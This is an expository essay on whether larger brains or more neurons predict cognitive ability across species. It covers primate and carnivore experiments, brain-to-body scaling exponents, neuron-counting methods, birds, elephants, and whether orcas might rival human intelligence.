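Capuchins are one counterexample, since they outscore gorillas on EQ but not in cognitive tests. Grand Valley State University's *Bigger Is Smarter!* describes a broader comparison, published in 2007 by the psychologist Robert Deaner and colleagues. They had previously combined the results of many experiments on primates and found that some species did consistently better across a wide range of tasks, which allowed them to estimate each species' general cognitive ability. They then tested how well eight brain measures predicted this estimate. Whole-brain size and neocortex size both predicted it well. The measures that corrected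 for body size did not, and changing the statistical assumptions did not alter these results.

Deaner argues that larger species have larger brains mostly because they are smarter. His colleague Carel van Schaik offers two reasons why they might be. Larger animals may be able to control more of their surroundings, so they have more to gain from intelligence, and they usually live longer, so they benefit from it for longer. The first reason reverses the usual order, because some power over the environment comes first and makes intelligence worth having.

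Deaner still expects larger bodies to need some extra brain for "neural traffic". Otherwise it would be puzzling that men have larger brains than women on average without any consistent difference in IQ, or that elephants and whales don't seem smarter than people.

In 2014 Evan MacLean and colleagues published a much larger experiment, with 567 animals from 36 species of mammals and birds. *The comparative science of “self-control”* describes its two tasks. In the first, an animal learned that food was always in the same place, then watched someone move it. The animal passed if it searched in the new place. In the second, it learned to take food from the open side of an opaque cylinder. The experimenters then swapped in a transparent cylinder, and the animal had to keep reaching around the side instead of bumping into the wall in front of the food. Absolute brain volume was the best predictor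 of success.

Both tasks mainly require an animal to hold back an obvious response, which is a narrow part of intelligence, so the result supports Deaner less strongly than it appears to. It may also not apply to mammals in general. *Self-control has a social role in primates* re-examines the task with the moving food and finds that only monkeys and apes did better than chance. MacLean's team had already reported a significant link between brain size and scores on this task in monkeys and apes, but not in other mammals. The samples outside that group were small (only three bird species, for example), so a real effect could have gone unnoticed.

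Birds are a problem for absolute brain size as a predictor of cognitive performance. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* (Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues, 2016) found that these birds did as well as apes at holding back a movement, with far smaller brains. Absolute brain size still predicted performance among the birds, as *Bird brains* (Chappell, 2016) points out. It seems to predict performance better within a group of similar animals than between groups, as Willemet's second objection would lead us to expect.

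The main evidence that relative brain size matters comes from carnivores. *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals*, a review that calls the link between brain size and cognition "highly controversial", cites a 2016 experiment by Sarah Benson-Amram and colleagues. They gave 140 zoo animals from 39 species a latched steel mesh box, scaled to the animal's size, with food inside. Forty-nine animals opened it, including nine of the 13 bears, but none of the five mongooses did. Species with large brains for their body mass did significantly better. Absolute brain volume was not a significant predictor of success.

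The animals that succeeded got faster with practice, which suggests that they learned how the latch worked rather than just using force. But success was only loosely related to relative brain size. Members of the dog family have some of the largest relative brains among carnivores, but only 6 of 25 opened the box. Cats have smaller relative brains and did slightly better, with 15 of 52 opening it.

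| Study | Animals | Task | Best predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaner and colleagues, 2007 | Primates | Many kinds of cognitive test, combined | Absolute size |
| MacLean and colleagues, 2014 | 36 species of mammals and birds | Holding back an obvious response | Absolute size |
| Benson-Amram and colleagues, 2016 | 39 species of carnivores | Opening a latched box | Relative size |

The three studies used different animals and different tasks, so it is hard to tell which difference produced their conflicting results. The most informative next step would be to give primates and carnivores the same set of tasks.

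### Results that depend on the dataset

Related studies of why some primates evolved larger brains than others have produced even less stable results. Shultz and Dunbar reviewed 44 analyses and found some consistency, with cognition and social life correlating with absolute brain size, and diet and life history with relative size. That fits Deaner's result, but many such analyses use the same few collections of brain measurements, so they are not 44 independent confirmations.

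Wartel, Lindenfors and Lind (2019), in *Whatever you want*, show how easily the conclusions change. They used data on 40 primate species and six traits that other researchers had proposed as explanations for brain size, such as group size, lifespan and the share of fruit in the diet. They fitted a model for every combination of one or more traits, always controlling for body mass, which makes 2^6 − 1 = 63 models. They did this once for the whole brain and once for the neocortex. Each trait appeared in 32 of the 63 models.

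Fruit significantly predicted whole-brain size in 26 of 32 models, but never neocortex size. The number of females in a group significantly predicted whole-brain size in only 4 of 32 models, but neocortex size in all 32. A researcher who wanted to show that either diet or social life drove brain evolution could have found support for it. The rate at which a species invents new behaviours, the closest of the six predictors to intelligence, was never significant.

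Changing the data had similar effects. When Wartel and colleagues updated the figures for diet and other traits in an earlier study, its link between eating fruit and brain size was no longer significant. When they used a different set of brain measurements, a previously non-significant link between group size and brain size became significant. They also recalculated "Dunbar's number", the estimate that the human brain limits people to social groups of about 150. With more data and a correction for how closely the species are related, their estimate was 22, with a range of uncertainty from almost zero to more than 300 million.

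Body size alone accounts for more than 90% of the variation in brain size among primates, which leaves little for any other trait to explain. With 40 species and so many traits that rise and fall together, unstable results are not surprising. These studies are about the causes of brain growth, so they don't directly contradict Deaner's finding about test performance, but they are a good reason not to trust a single correlation between relative brain size and anything else. Researchers also disagree about how to correct for body size. Deaner and colleagues (2000), in *Comparative tests of primate cognition*, had already found that different methods produce different results, and *Why big brains?* reports that there is still little clarity about which correction to use.

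### How large a correction

All the simple measures are versions of one formula:

score = brain mass / body mass^b.

If b is 1, the score is the ratio of brain to body. If b is 2/3, it is EQ, apart from a constant, and if b is 0, it is absolute brain size. The best value of b could also be between these.

Van Schaik, Triki and colleagues (2021), in *A farewell to EQ*, looked for a value of b that reflects only how much brain a larger body needs. Ideally, we would compare animals with the same body plan and intelligence but different weights, because any extra brain in the heavier ones would then be due to their extra body. The closest natural case is a species whose males are much larger than its females. From primates of this kind, van Schaik and colleagues estimate b at about 0.27, and they report that the resulting scores fit primate test results better than EQ does. The method assumes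 that males and females of a species are about equally intelligent, as does Deaner's remark about men and women.

Other data give higher figures. In 376 vertebrate species, Baker and colleagues found an average slope of 0.41 among individuals of the same species. We can also estimate a value from the carnivore experiment. In its main statistical model, greater brain volume raised the chance of opening the box (coefficient 8.5) and greater body mass lowered it (coefficient 4.6). These effects cancel out if brain volume rises with body mass to the power 4.6/8.5, or about 0.54. This estimate is rough because both coefficients are very uncertain.

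With each exponent, we can calculate how large a brain a 5,000 kg animal would need to get the same score as a human.

| b | Basis | Brain needed at 5,000 kg |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Absolute brain size | 1.35 kg |
| 0.27 | Males and females of the same primate species | 4.4 kg |
| 0.41 | Individuals within vertebrate species | 8.0 kg |
| 0.54 | Carnivores opening boxes | 14 kg |
| 0.67 | EQ | 24 kg |
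| 1 | Ratio of brain to body | 104 kg |

An elephant's brain weighs about 4.6 kg, so elephants and humans score equally when the exponent b is about 0.28. If the primate estimate applied to elephants, they would score slightly higher than humans. With EQ's exponent, an elephant's brain is less than a fifth of the size needed to match humans. A large body can therefore explain why elephants are less intelligent than people only if the true exponent is well above the primate estimate. The carnivore estimate is high enough, but it comes from a single task.

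Applying a primate exponent to an elephant is a large extrapolation, because the method depends on comparing animals with the same body plan, and applying it to AI would be an even larger one. Mark Changizi, writing for Science 2.0, suggests that AI researchers may be freer than nature to shrink the body a brain has to serve, but adds that they would first have to decide what counts as a machine's body. Whatever the value of b, the formula also treats a gram of elephant brain as equal to a gram of human brain, although the two contain very different numbers of cortical neurons.

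## Do more neurons mean more cognitive ability?

Counting the neurons in a large brain is difficult because there are billions of them, packed much more densely in some regions than in others. The traditional method, stereology, counts cells in thin slices and extrapolates, which works best in small, well-defined structures. *Isotropic Fractionator* (Herculano-Houzel and Lent, 2005) introduced a quicker method that begins by dissolving the tissue.

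The researcher grinds up a piece of brain in detergent, which breaks open the cells but leaves their nuclei whole. Each brain cell has one nucleus, so counting nuclei is as good as counting cells. Shaking spreads the nuclei evenly through the liquid, and the researcher counts a few small samples under a microscope. An antibody then picks out nuclei that contain NeuN, a protein found in most neurons but not in other cells. This gives

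neurons = nuclei per millilitre × millilitres of liquid × share of nuclei with NeuN.

If a mouse's cortex produced 10 millilitres of liquid with 1.8 million nuclei per millilitre, and 55% of the nuclei had NeuN, the estimate would be 9.9 million neurons.

The results usually agree with those from stereology. But *Layer-specific cellular composition of mouse primary somatosensory and human temporal cortex* warns that grinding can destroy some nuclei, and the neuron count also depends on how accurately the stain identifies neurons. *Total Number Is Important* raises the more basic objection that the method destroys all information about how the cells were arranged. It can therefore show that two brains differ in cell number, but not whether they differ in organisation.

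### Two scaling rules

Biologists used to assume that all mammal brains scale in the same way. Herculano-Houzel, Manger and Kaas (2014), in *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, compared 41 species and found that primates are an exception. In the other mammals, species with more cortical neurons also have larger ones, so the cortex gains weight much faster than it gains cells. In primates the neurons hardly get larger. The fitted relations are

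cortical mass ∝ (cortical neurons)^1.09 in primates,

cortical mass ∝ (cortical neurons)^1.69 in other mammals.

A cortex with ten times as many neurons as another is about 12 times as heavy in primates, but about 49 times as heavy in other mammals. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues compare the cells in brain tissue to peaches in a bowl, because fewer fit if they are bigger. Their sample had no carnivores, bats or whales.

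A rodent with 100 billion neurons would need a brain of more than 45 kg and a body of 109 tonnes, while a primate with as many would need a brain of only 1.45 kg and a body of 73 kg, close to a human's (Azevedo 2009). People have about as many neurons as we'd expect in a primate with a brain of their size, so their advantage over an ox or an elephant comes partly from being primates, which have small neurons.

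### Humans, elephants and apes

The same method gives these counts for humans and for an African elephant. The elephant figures come from *The elephant brain in numbers*.

| | Human | African elephant |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons in the whole brain | 86 billion | 257 billion |
| Neurons in the cerebellum | 69 billion | 251 billion |
| Neurons in the cerebral cortex | 16.3 billion | 5.6 billion |
| Mass of the cortex | 1,233 g | 2,848 g |
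| Neurons per gram of cortex | 13 million | 2 million |

The elephant's cortex is more than twice as heavy as the human cortex but has about a third as many neurons. Humans have the most cortical neurons, followed by gorillas and orangutans with about 9 billion, chimpanzees with 8 billion, elephants, and then macaques and baboons with 1 to 3 billion. This is a much more plausible ranking of cognitive ability than a ranking by brain weight. But it is less certain than it looks, because the ape figures are estimates and the elephant figures come from doubling the results for half of one male's brain.

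Counting only the neurons in the cortex also needs justification. Herculano-Houzel had earlier proposed that cognitive ability depends on the neurons of the cortex and cerebellum together, but elephants have three times as many of those as humans. Dropping the cerebellum after seeing that result looks like choosing the measure that ranks humans first.

A better defence of the original proposal is to discount the elephant's extra cerebellar neurons. Other mammals average about 4.2 neurons in the cerebellum for each one in the cortex, but the elephant has 44.8. With the usual ratio, its cerebellum would have about 23 billion neurons, and the two structures together would have 29 billion, against 85 billion in a human. The proposal then holds, provided that the other 227 billion neurons don't help an elephant think. The elephant team also favours the trunk as the explanation for these extra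 neurons, but calls this speculation. Testing it would require tracing the neurons' connections.

The human counts are uncertain too. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, points out that the famous figure of 86 billion comes from the brains of four men. With so few brains, the 95% confidence interval for the average is

86 ± 3.18 × 8.1/√4, or about 73 to 99 billion.

A second laboratory used the same method on five elderly women and got an interval of 61 to 73 billion neurons. Nobody has explained why the two laboratories' results differ. Goriely doubts that sex explains it, and age might not either, because people seem to lose few cortical neurons in normal ageing.

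*The uniqueness of the human brain* gives averages from three studies of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion neurons in the human cortex. Even the lowest is almost twice the elephant's count, so we can be fairly confident that humans have more cortical neurons than elephants. The comparison with chimpanzees is less certain, since humans could have anywhere from 1.3 to 2.6 times as many. Some individuals in the study with the lowest average had as few as 7.2 billion, which is below the estimate for a chimpanzee. If both numbers are right, the number of cortical neurons alone can't explain the difference in cognitive ability between the two species.

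### Birds

Birds are the most convincing evidence that the number of neurons matters more than brain weight. Olkowicz, Kocourek and colleagues (2016), in *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain*, counted cells in 28 species and found that parrots and songbirds, which include crows, have on average twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass. According to Vanderbilt University's *Study gives new meaning to the term ‘bird brain’* (2016), a macaw has more neurons in its forebrain than a macaque, although the macaw's brain is the size of a walnut and the macaque's is the size of a lemon. Extra weight makes flying harder, which probably favoured small, tightly packed neurons.

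This only partly explains how crows do so well with such small brains. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* found ravens comparable to great apes, and other crows did as well as apes at holding back a movement. Yet a rook, in the same family, has about 1.5 billion neurons in its whole brain, less than a fifth of the estimate for a chimpanzee's cortex. Either these tests are too easy to reveal the apes' advantage or crows get more cognitive ability from each neuron.

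*Neuron numbers link innovativeness with both absolute and relative brain size* (2022) estimated neuron numbers for 111 bird species and compared them with a record of the birds' innovations in the wild. That record contains over 4,400 new ways of feeding, according to ScienceAlert's *These are the traits that make some birds smarter than others*. Species with more neurons in the pallium, the bird counterpart of the cortex, innovated more. Extra neurons in this region make a brain larger both in absolute terms and relative to the body, which may be why researchers have found support for both measures.

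Brain size predicts innovation less reliably than neuron counts do. *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission* reports that innovation in birds correlates with relative brain size but not with absolute brain size, because ostriches, emus and turkeys have large bodies and innovate little. *Behavioral innovation promotes alien bird invasions* found no correlation between innovation and brain size among 144 species that people had introduced to new regions. The innovation records are also open to criticism, because they include an innovation only if someone sees it and publishes it. *Palaeognath birds innovate to solve a novel foraging problem* reports that members of the group that includes ostriches and emus innovated successfully in a set task, so a bird with few recorded innovations may still be able to innovate.

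AI Impacts' *Investigation into the relationship between neuron count and intelligence* (2019) tried to compare birds and primates directly. It compared a macaw and a squirrel monkey, with 3.1 and 3.2 billion neurons, with a grey parrot and an owl monkey, which have about half as many. Seventy-seven online workers and a six-person panel that included the study's author read descriptions of the animals' behaviour in the wild, without being told the species, and rated how cognitively complex it was. Overall, they rated the two animals with more neurons above the two with fewer, and did not consistently favour either birds or primates.

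The result depends heavily on tool use, which the online workers considered the most informative category. The squirrel monkey beat the owl monkey by 3.7 points in that category. In navigation and choice of shelter, the owl monkey beat the macaw by 1.5 points despite having half the neurons, and the animals didn't differ significantly in care of young. The owl monkey and grey parrot scored low on tool use because the author found no reports of either using tools in the wild, although grey parrots have done so in captivity. So the survey may partly measure how closely biologists have watched each animal. The raters weren't experts, and nobody has checked this method against proper tests. AI Impacts treats the results as suggestive but inconclusive, which seems right for a sample of four animals.

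### Differences between people

Among people, the correlation between brain size and IQ is roughly 0.2 to 0.3, and childhood nutrition or disease may account for some of it. Age can also inflate the correlation in a sample that mixes young and old people, because brain size and performance on many tests both decline with age.

Comparing siblings removes some of these problems. Siblings usually grow up in the same home, so if the one with the larger brain still tends to score higher, differences in wealth or diet between families can't be the reason, though an illness that affected only one child could be. Siblings also have similar brain sizes, so measurement error makes up more of the measured difference between them. A weak or missing correlation in a small sibling study is therefore hard to interpret.

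A correlation this weak is compatible with a strong one between species. Suppose that ability rises by b for each unit of log brain size, that brain sizes in the group have a spread of s (the standard deviation of their logarithms), and that everything else that affects ability has a spread of σ. The correlation is then

r = bs / √(b²s² + σ²).

If bs is about a quarter of σ, as it might be among people, r is 0.25. In a group whose brain sizes vary ten times as much, with b and σ unchanged, r is 0.93. Ten times is not extreme, since most human brains differ in weight by less than a factor of two, while brain weights differed about 500-fold in one comparison of 25 primate species that Mahon cites.

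The correlation between brain size and IQ among humans suggests that size alone doesn't explain the whole gap between humans and chimpanzees. If brain size has a standard deviation of about 10% among people, shrinking a human brain to the size of a chimpanzee's would be a change of about 12.6 standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.2 to 0.3, that would lower IQ by about 38 to 57 points. People who score 50 points below average usually still learn to speak, and chimpanzees don't. However, this extrapolation goes far beyond any data, and there could be a threshold somewhere between the two brain sizes.

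The calculation is about volume, however, which may be a poor guide to neuron number within a species. In *Why Should Intelligence Be Related To Neuron Count?* (2025), Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten notes that, as far as he knows, nobody has tested whether people with higher IQs have more neurons. Such a test is difficult because counting neurons means dissolving the brain. Among the five women whose brains Goriely discusses, the lightest brain weighed 1,014 g and had 72 billion neurons, while the heaviest weighed 1,403 g and had 63 billion. Five brains are too few to establish a pattern, but these don't support the idea that a bigger human brain has more neurons.

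The evidence from mice is better. Herculano-Houzel, Messeder and colleagues (2015), in *When larger brains do not have more neurons*, examined 19 male mice born in the same week. The number of neurons varied 1.63-fold between them but brain mass only 1.33-fold, because mice with more neurons tended to have smaller neurons. Across most mammal species, by contrast, more neurons go with larger neurons. *Larger Fish Have Larger Brains With More Neurons* likewise found no relation between brain size and number of neurons within groups of fish, though it did find one across groups. But when breeders select for brain size, the number of neurons changes to match, according to *Artificial selection on brain size*. Evolution could therefore produce a strong relation between brain size and number of neurons across species from differences that are hardly visible within one.

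Mice can also get better at learning without larger brains. *Evolution of cellular architecture and function of the hippocampus* (Goncerzewicz, Bonda-Ostaszewska and colleagues, 2025) reports on mice bred for a high or low resting metabolism. The high-metabolism mice had done better in learning tests, but neither their brains nor the hippocampus, a structure important for memory, was larger. In one part of the hippocampus they had more dendritic spines, the tiny outgrowths where neurons receive signals, and the whole structure showed signs of higher energy use. Their neurons were more densely packed than those of randomly bred mice, but not significantly more than those of the low-metabolism mice, which suggests that connections and energy matter as well as the number of neurons. Several of these results are borderline statistically significant, and the study had only one breeding line of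 each selected type.

### Why number might matter

It is unclear why more neurons should help with reasoning. In a typical IQ question, someone has to complete an unfamiliar pattern within a minute, and Alexander wonders how billions of extra neurons would help. One possibility is that they store more examples to compare with the new pattern. He finds this unconvincing because someone who has practised on thousands of such puzzles remembers more examples than a gifted beginner but may still do worse.

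The explanation he prefers comes from research on artificial neural networks. A network has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so each neuron helps represent several. This overlap makes the concepts harder to use precisely. More neurons reduce the overlap, so a person with more of them might search more accurately through possible answers before losing track of the problem.

A friend whom Alexander quotes adds that larger networks can represent more functions. For example, we can approximate a smooth curve with short straight lines, and doubling the number of lines cuts the error to about a quarter. A network with more neurons than it needs also has many ways to get nearly the right answer, so it is more likely to reach one early in learning. If brains work like this, having too few neurons would severely limit ability, but each further doubling would reduce the error by a smaller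 absolute amount than the last.

These ideas are plausible, but most of the support for them comes from machines, where the comparison with neurons is loose. Developers usually measure an AI model's size by its number of parameters, most of which are connection strengths. The closest equivalent in a brain is the synapse, where one neuron passes signals to another. Mahon reports that in part of the temporal lobe, humans have about 4,850 synapses per neuron and chimpanzees 2,885. Humans have about twice as many cortical neurons as chimpanzees, so if those synapse counts per neuron held across the whole cortex, humans would have about 3.4 times as many cortical synapses.

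Counting synapses would give results close to those from measuring brain size. The number of synapses per cubic millimetre varied less than twofold across those 25 primate species, so a primate's total depends mainly on the volume of its cortex. If an elephant had as many synapses per gram of cortex as a human, it would have 2.3 times as many in total. The elephant team didn't count synapses, so when it argues that humans have more computing capacity than elephants, it assumes that the neuron is the right unit. The analogy with AI gives some reason to doubt that assumption.

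### The costs of more neurons

Neurons use a lot of energy. Within a given part of the brain, mammals seem to use about the same energy per neuron whether the cells are large or small, so doubling the number of neurons roughly doubles the energy they use. Goncerzewicz and colleagues put the brain's share of resting metabolism at about 8% in mice, over 10% in primates and 20% in humans. Neurons in the cerebellum use about a tenth as much energy as those in the cortex, according to AI Impacts. The elephant's 251 billion cerebellar neurons would then use about as much energy as 25 billion cortical neurons.

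Adding neurons also requires more wiring. If every neuron connected to every other, doubling the neurons would quadruple the connections. Real brains avoid this by connecting each neuron to only a small fraction of the rest. *The evolution of quantitative sensitivity* describes how brain growth pushes neurons apart and can lead to a more modular brain, in which more processing happens locally. Mahon gives about 10 to 15 distinct cortical areas for small-brained mammals and perhaps nearly 200 for humans. The number of neurons is therefore hard to separate from their organisation, because a brain that adds neurons usually has to rearrange them as well.

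Signals also have farther to travel in a larger brain, which can delay them. A human brain weighs about 3.5 times as much as a chimpanzee's, so it is about 1.5 times as large in each dimension. Signals therefore take about 50% longer to cross it unless they travel faster, and faster fibres are usually thicker and take up more room. Chappell suggests that the small, closely packed neurons of birds may let them process information more quickly. This would be one way for a crow to get more out of each neuron than an ape.

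### Number or organisation

AI Impacts found that in laboratory tests on primates, a twofold difference in neurons was about the smallest that reliably produced a difference in performance. Humans have perhaps twice as many cortical neurons as chimpanzees. If a difference of that size is barely noticeable among other primates, something else must explain why the difference between humans and chimpanzees is so large. One candidate is better algorithms for learning and reasoning, and Yudkowsky's argument from the slow growth of hominid brains also supports this explanation.

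The fossil record offers some support. *Homo floresiensis*, which lived on an Indonesian island until about 50,000 years ago, had a brain of around 430 cubic centimetres, about as large as an ape's, but Mahon credits it with sophisticated tools. Its neurons may have been better organised than a chimpanzee's, though we can't tell from a skull how they were organised or how many there were. The anthropologist Ralph Holloway, quoted in *Molecular Insights into Human Brain Evolution*, thinks the brain's reorganisation was at least as important in human evolution as its growth.

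A comparison of carnivores also suggests that neuron count doesn't fully explain cognitive ability. *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain* counted cortical neurons in eight carnivore species and found the most in dogs. But in the latched-box experiment with zoo carnivores, members of the dog family did much worse than bears. Bears' paws may be better suited to opening a latch, so this is weaker evidence than a wider set of tests would provide.

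Anatomists have found little in the human brain that looks new in design. *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor* describes it as more or less a scaled-up primate brain. It grows larger mainly because the rapid growth of the fetal brain continues into infancy, which changes in a few regulating genes could achieve. Mahon finds that the main cell types and circuits are very similar across mammals, and that the human frontal lobe is about as large as we'd expect in an ape with a brain of human size. A change in a single gene, TKTL1, may also have given modern humans and Neanderthals different numbers of neurons, even though their brains were similar in size. When researchers put the modern human version of the gene into the developing cortex of mice, it promoted neuron production, but the Neanderthal version did not.

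Bird brains suggest that cognitive ability doesn't depend on one particular arrangement of neurons. The mammalian cortex has layers, whereas a crow's pallium groups its neurons in clusters. *NSF Workshop Report*, a 2025 review of research on animal intelligence, notes that parts of the bird pallium nevertheless process sensory information in layers and columns, much as the cortex does. Mammals and birds may have evolved the same useful circuit separately, or they may have inherited parts of it from a common ancestor.

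The anatomy gives good reason to doubt that humans needed a radically new kind of brain, but it is weaker evidence about whether the brain's algorithms changed. Small changes in how strongly neurons connect, or in when those connections stop changing, could make a brain learn much better while hardly affecting its cell count. More neurons probably explain some of the difference between humans and other apes, since birds and primates with more neurons tend to perform better. But a twofold increase looks too small to explain most of that difference unless humans also used their neurons better or had much more to learn from one another.

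## Why have whales and elephants not gained human power?

Elephants have about a third as many cortical neurons as humans, which fits a simple rule that more cortical neurons mean more ability. Whales may be an exception, because the highest published counts are about 37 billion for the long-finned pilot whale and 43 billion for the orca, compared with 16 to 21 billion for humans. If those counts are right and every neuron adds ability, orcas should be better thinkers than people. Yet orcas have nothing resembling human technology, and people keep them in aquariums.

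### Counting a whale's neurons

Both of the high figures come from stereology, which scales up from small samples. Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues (2014), in *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, used ten pilot whales from a hunt in the Faroe Islands. They sliced one hemisphere of each brain, took small bars of cortex from throughout the slices, and counted an average of 198 neurons per animal. They then calculated

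neurons in the cortex = neurons per cubic centimetre × volume of the cortex,

which is 30.9 million × 1,209, or about 37 billion. Each neuron they saw therefore stands for nearly 190 million.

Ridgway and colleagues used cell counts from the mid-1980s, taken from four places in the cortex of one adult orca. The counts averaged 16,270 neurons per cubic millimetre. Grey matter made up 44% of the 6,215 g brain, or about 2,640 cubic centimetres, and multiplying that volume by the average density gives 43 billion neurons.

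A recount of another species casts doubt on these figures. Stereology had given the minke whale 12.8 billion cortical neurons, but *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* reports only 3.2 billion from dissolving the tissue and counting nuclei. That is close to what its authors expected from whales' hoofed relatives, such as pigs and giraffes. For this group they use

cortical neurons ≈ 25.4 million × (brain mass in grams)^0.6,

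which gives an orca about 4.7 billion, fewer than an elephant or a chimpanzee.

They blame the higher figure on undersampling, since the earlier minke team counted at most 215 neurons per brain. Ridgway and colleagues mention the same suspicion about a count of 14.9 billion for the harbour porpoise, which would give this small animal nearly as many neurons as a human. But a small sample mainly makes an estimate noisy. If the samples are random, counting 198 neurons gives an error of about 1/√198, or 7%, and the estimates for all ten pilot whales fell between 29 and 46 billion. An estimate several times too high also requires a bias, such as sampling the densest places or mistaking other cells for neurons.

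The orca figure has one such bias. Its average gives every layer of the cortex equal weight, although the outermost layer is thick and has almost no neurons, while the next is the most crowded. If the outermost layer takes up 30% of the thickness, the next 10%, and the other four 15% each, the total falls from 43 billion neurons to about 34 billion, still far above 4.7 billion.

The dissolving method could instead undercount neurons if its stain misses some of them. The minke recount argues that the method works because the earlier study found a similar number of glia. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the recount found 133 billion non-neuronal cells in the cortex, and 9.6 billion unstained neurons would be only 7% of that total, too few to noticeably affect the match. The match with hoofed animals is better evidence, because a staining failure could produce the expected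 number of neurons only by coincidence.

However, the recount covers one whale, a filter feeder only distantly related to orcas. Another reported count, also from dissolved tissue, is about 11.9 billion for the short-finned pilot whale, while the formula predicts 3.0 billion. If that count is right, the orca's total could be around 20 billion. The figure of 43 billion is probably too high, but nobody yet knows whether orcas have more cortical neurons than people.

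### What the animals do

Off the Antarctic Peninsula, orcas swim side by side towards an ice floe to make a wave that washes a seal off it into the sea. Pitman and Durban's *Cooperative hunting behavior, prey selectivity and prey handling* describes 75 hours of observation in January 2009. The orcas made 120 waves in 22 attacks and caught 12 of the 16 Weddell seals they went after. A successful attack took about four waves on average. The orcas preferred Weddell seals, which made up only 15% of the seals on the ice but 14 of the 15 kills the observers could identify.

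The filmmaker Bertie Gregory, who has followed these orcas for a decade, told National Geographic that they learn the technique over decades. He is probably right, but watching them can't by itself rule out an inherited tendency. Inuit hunters interviewed for *Prey items and predation behavior of killer whales (Orcinus orca) in Nunavut* also describe orcas washing seals off small floes in the Arctic. Either orcas at opposite ends of the Earth invented the technique separately, or something they share makes it easy to discover.

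Other hunting habits last a long time and involve the young. *First longitudinal study of seal-feeding killer whales* identified at least 13 orcas off Norway that regularly hunt seals, three of them over nearly three decades. In *Foraging behaviour and ecology of transient killer whales*, females did most of the work in killing grey whale calves, and orca calves as young as six months took part. Newcomers joined in 15 of the 19 successful hunts, to help kill the calf or to share the meat. *Interactions Between Killer Whales (Orcinus orca) and Neonate Long‐Finned Pilot Whales* cites cases of adults and juveniles practising hunting together, which may be teaching.

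The best evidence that whales copy one another comes from humpbacks. Some humpbacks in the Gulf of Maine began to slap the water with their tails before trapping fish in a ring of bubbles. *Culture and conservation in baleen whales* reports that the habit spread to nearly 40% of the identified population. In records of 653 whales, each seen at least 20 times, models that included social learning fitted the spread far better than models without it.

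More evidence about abstract thinking comes from experiments with captive dolphins. In the 1980s the psychologist Louis Herman and his colleagues taught two bottlenose dolphins artificial languages, one made of sounds and the other of gestures. The dolphins obeyed instructions of up to five words, including combinations that were new to them. They also used word order to tell an instruction to take a hoop to a pipe from one to take the pipe to the hoop. This shows that dolphins can learn rules for combining symbols, but not that they have anything like this in the wild, and following an instruction is easier than composing one. According to Mortensen and colleagues, the neuroscientist Paul Manger points out that dolphins fail the hardest tests of tracking hidden objects.

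Elephants can do more with objects than whales can because they have trunks. In 2001 Benjamin Hart and his colleagues gave 13 captive Asian elephants branches that were too long for swatting flies. Eight made a smaller switch, usually by holding the branch down with a foot and tearing a piece off. In 2011 Preston Foerder and his colleagues hung food out of reach of three Asian elephants. One, a seven-year-old male, moved a large plastic cube under the food and stood on it, without earlier trial and error. When the cube was missing, he used other objects and tried stacking smaller ones.

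None of the elephants used a stick to get the food. The researchers suggest that an elephant holding a stick can't use its trunk to smell where the food is. If so, earlier tests with sticks may have underrated elephants.

### Four explanations

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Their ability is lower than the highest counts suggest | They do no better than monkeys or apes on problems that need no hands, even after long training |
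| They are able but lack hands, fire and durable materials | They do very well on such problems, and better means of handling objects would greatly increase their power |
| They lack open-ended language or cumulative culture | Individuals solve hard problems, but their techniques don't build up over generations |
| Their surroundings never rewarded technology | Their abilities are greatest in hunting and social life, and may or may not extend further |

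Whale anatomy provides some support for the first explanation. Whale cortex lacks the layer that receives most sensory information in primates. The minke whale's cortical neurons also have fewer branches and fewer contact points than a giraffe's, so each may process less information. Ridgway and colleagues warn that differences in how the brains were preserved could exaggerate this contrast.

Manger has also proposed that whale brains grew large to keep warm, because water removes heat about 90 times as fast as air. All the cortical neurons examined in minke whales contain a protein linked to heat production, compared with about 35% in their hoofed relatives. But warmth can't easily explain why Cuvier's beaked whale, which dives into deeper, colder water, has a much smaller brain than an orca of similar size. The beaked whale's longest recorded dive lasted 137.5 minutes, while an orca manages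 little more than ten. Ridgway and colleagues think the orca's brain shortens its dives by using more oxygen. If that is right, the larger brain must help orcas in some other way, perhaps in catching fast prey or living in groups.

Living in water without hands must be part of the reason whales have not gained human power. Nobody can light a fire underwater, so a marine species can't cook, fire clay or smelt metal, however intelligent it is. Some Australian dolphins carry sponges on their snouts while searching the seabed for food, but a snout can't handle objects as well as a hand can. Living on land and being able to grasp things aren't enough, however. Elephants have trunks, access to wood and stone, and a habitat where grass fires are common, but their known tools are not much more complex than a trimmed branch. Hands could still help an orca considerably, because orcas may be better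 than elephants at the kind of thinking that toolmaking requires.

The third explanation fits what people have seen of whale traditions so far. The humpbacks added the tail slap to an older technique, which is what a first step in cumulative culture would look like, but nobody has documented a long series of such steps. However, biologists have followed individual whales for only a few decades, and someone who watched a band of early humans for that long might not have seen their tools improve either.

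The fourth explanation is about why the other conditions never changed. A slightly cleverer human ancestor could make a better spear and eat better, while a slightly cleverer orca perhaps caught a few more seals. This would have slowed the evolution of technical ability in orcas, but it doesn't set a firm limit, since humans can learn algebra even though their ancestors weren't selected for it.

These explanations can all be true at once, so the whales' lack of technology is weak evidence about their intelligence. An orca would have no metal tools whether it was as intelligent as a monkey or as a person. We therefore can't infer from their lack of power which of the two returns was low.

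### Could a trained orca outthink a person?

In 2024 Skade argued that orcas might match or exceed humans at abstract problems if they had a comparable education. Skade starts from the count of 43 billion neurons in orcas, about twice the stereological figure of 21 billion for humans, and sees no obvious reason why orca intelligence should generalise to science less well than human intelligence did. Skade also draws hope from Herman's results with dolphins, which have much smaller brains than orcas.

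Skade once gave a 20% chance that the average orca has at least six standard deviations more potential than the average human. Only about one person in a billion would be that far above average. Skade now thinks orcas are very probably not smarter than the smartest humans, though they may be near the human level.

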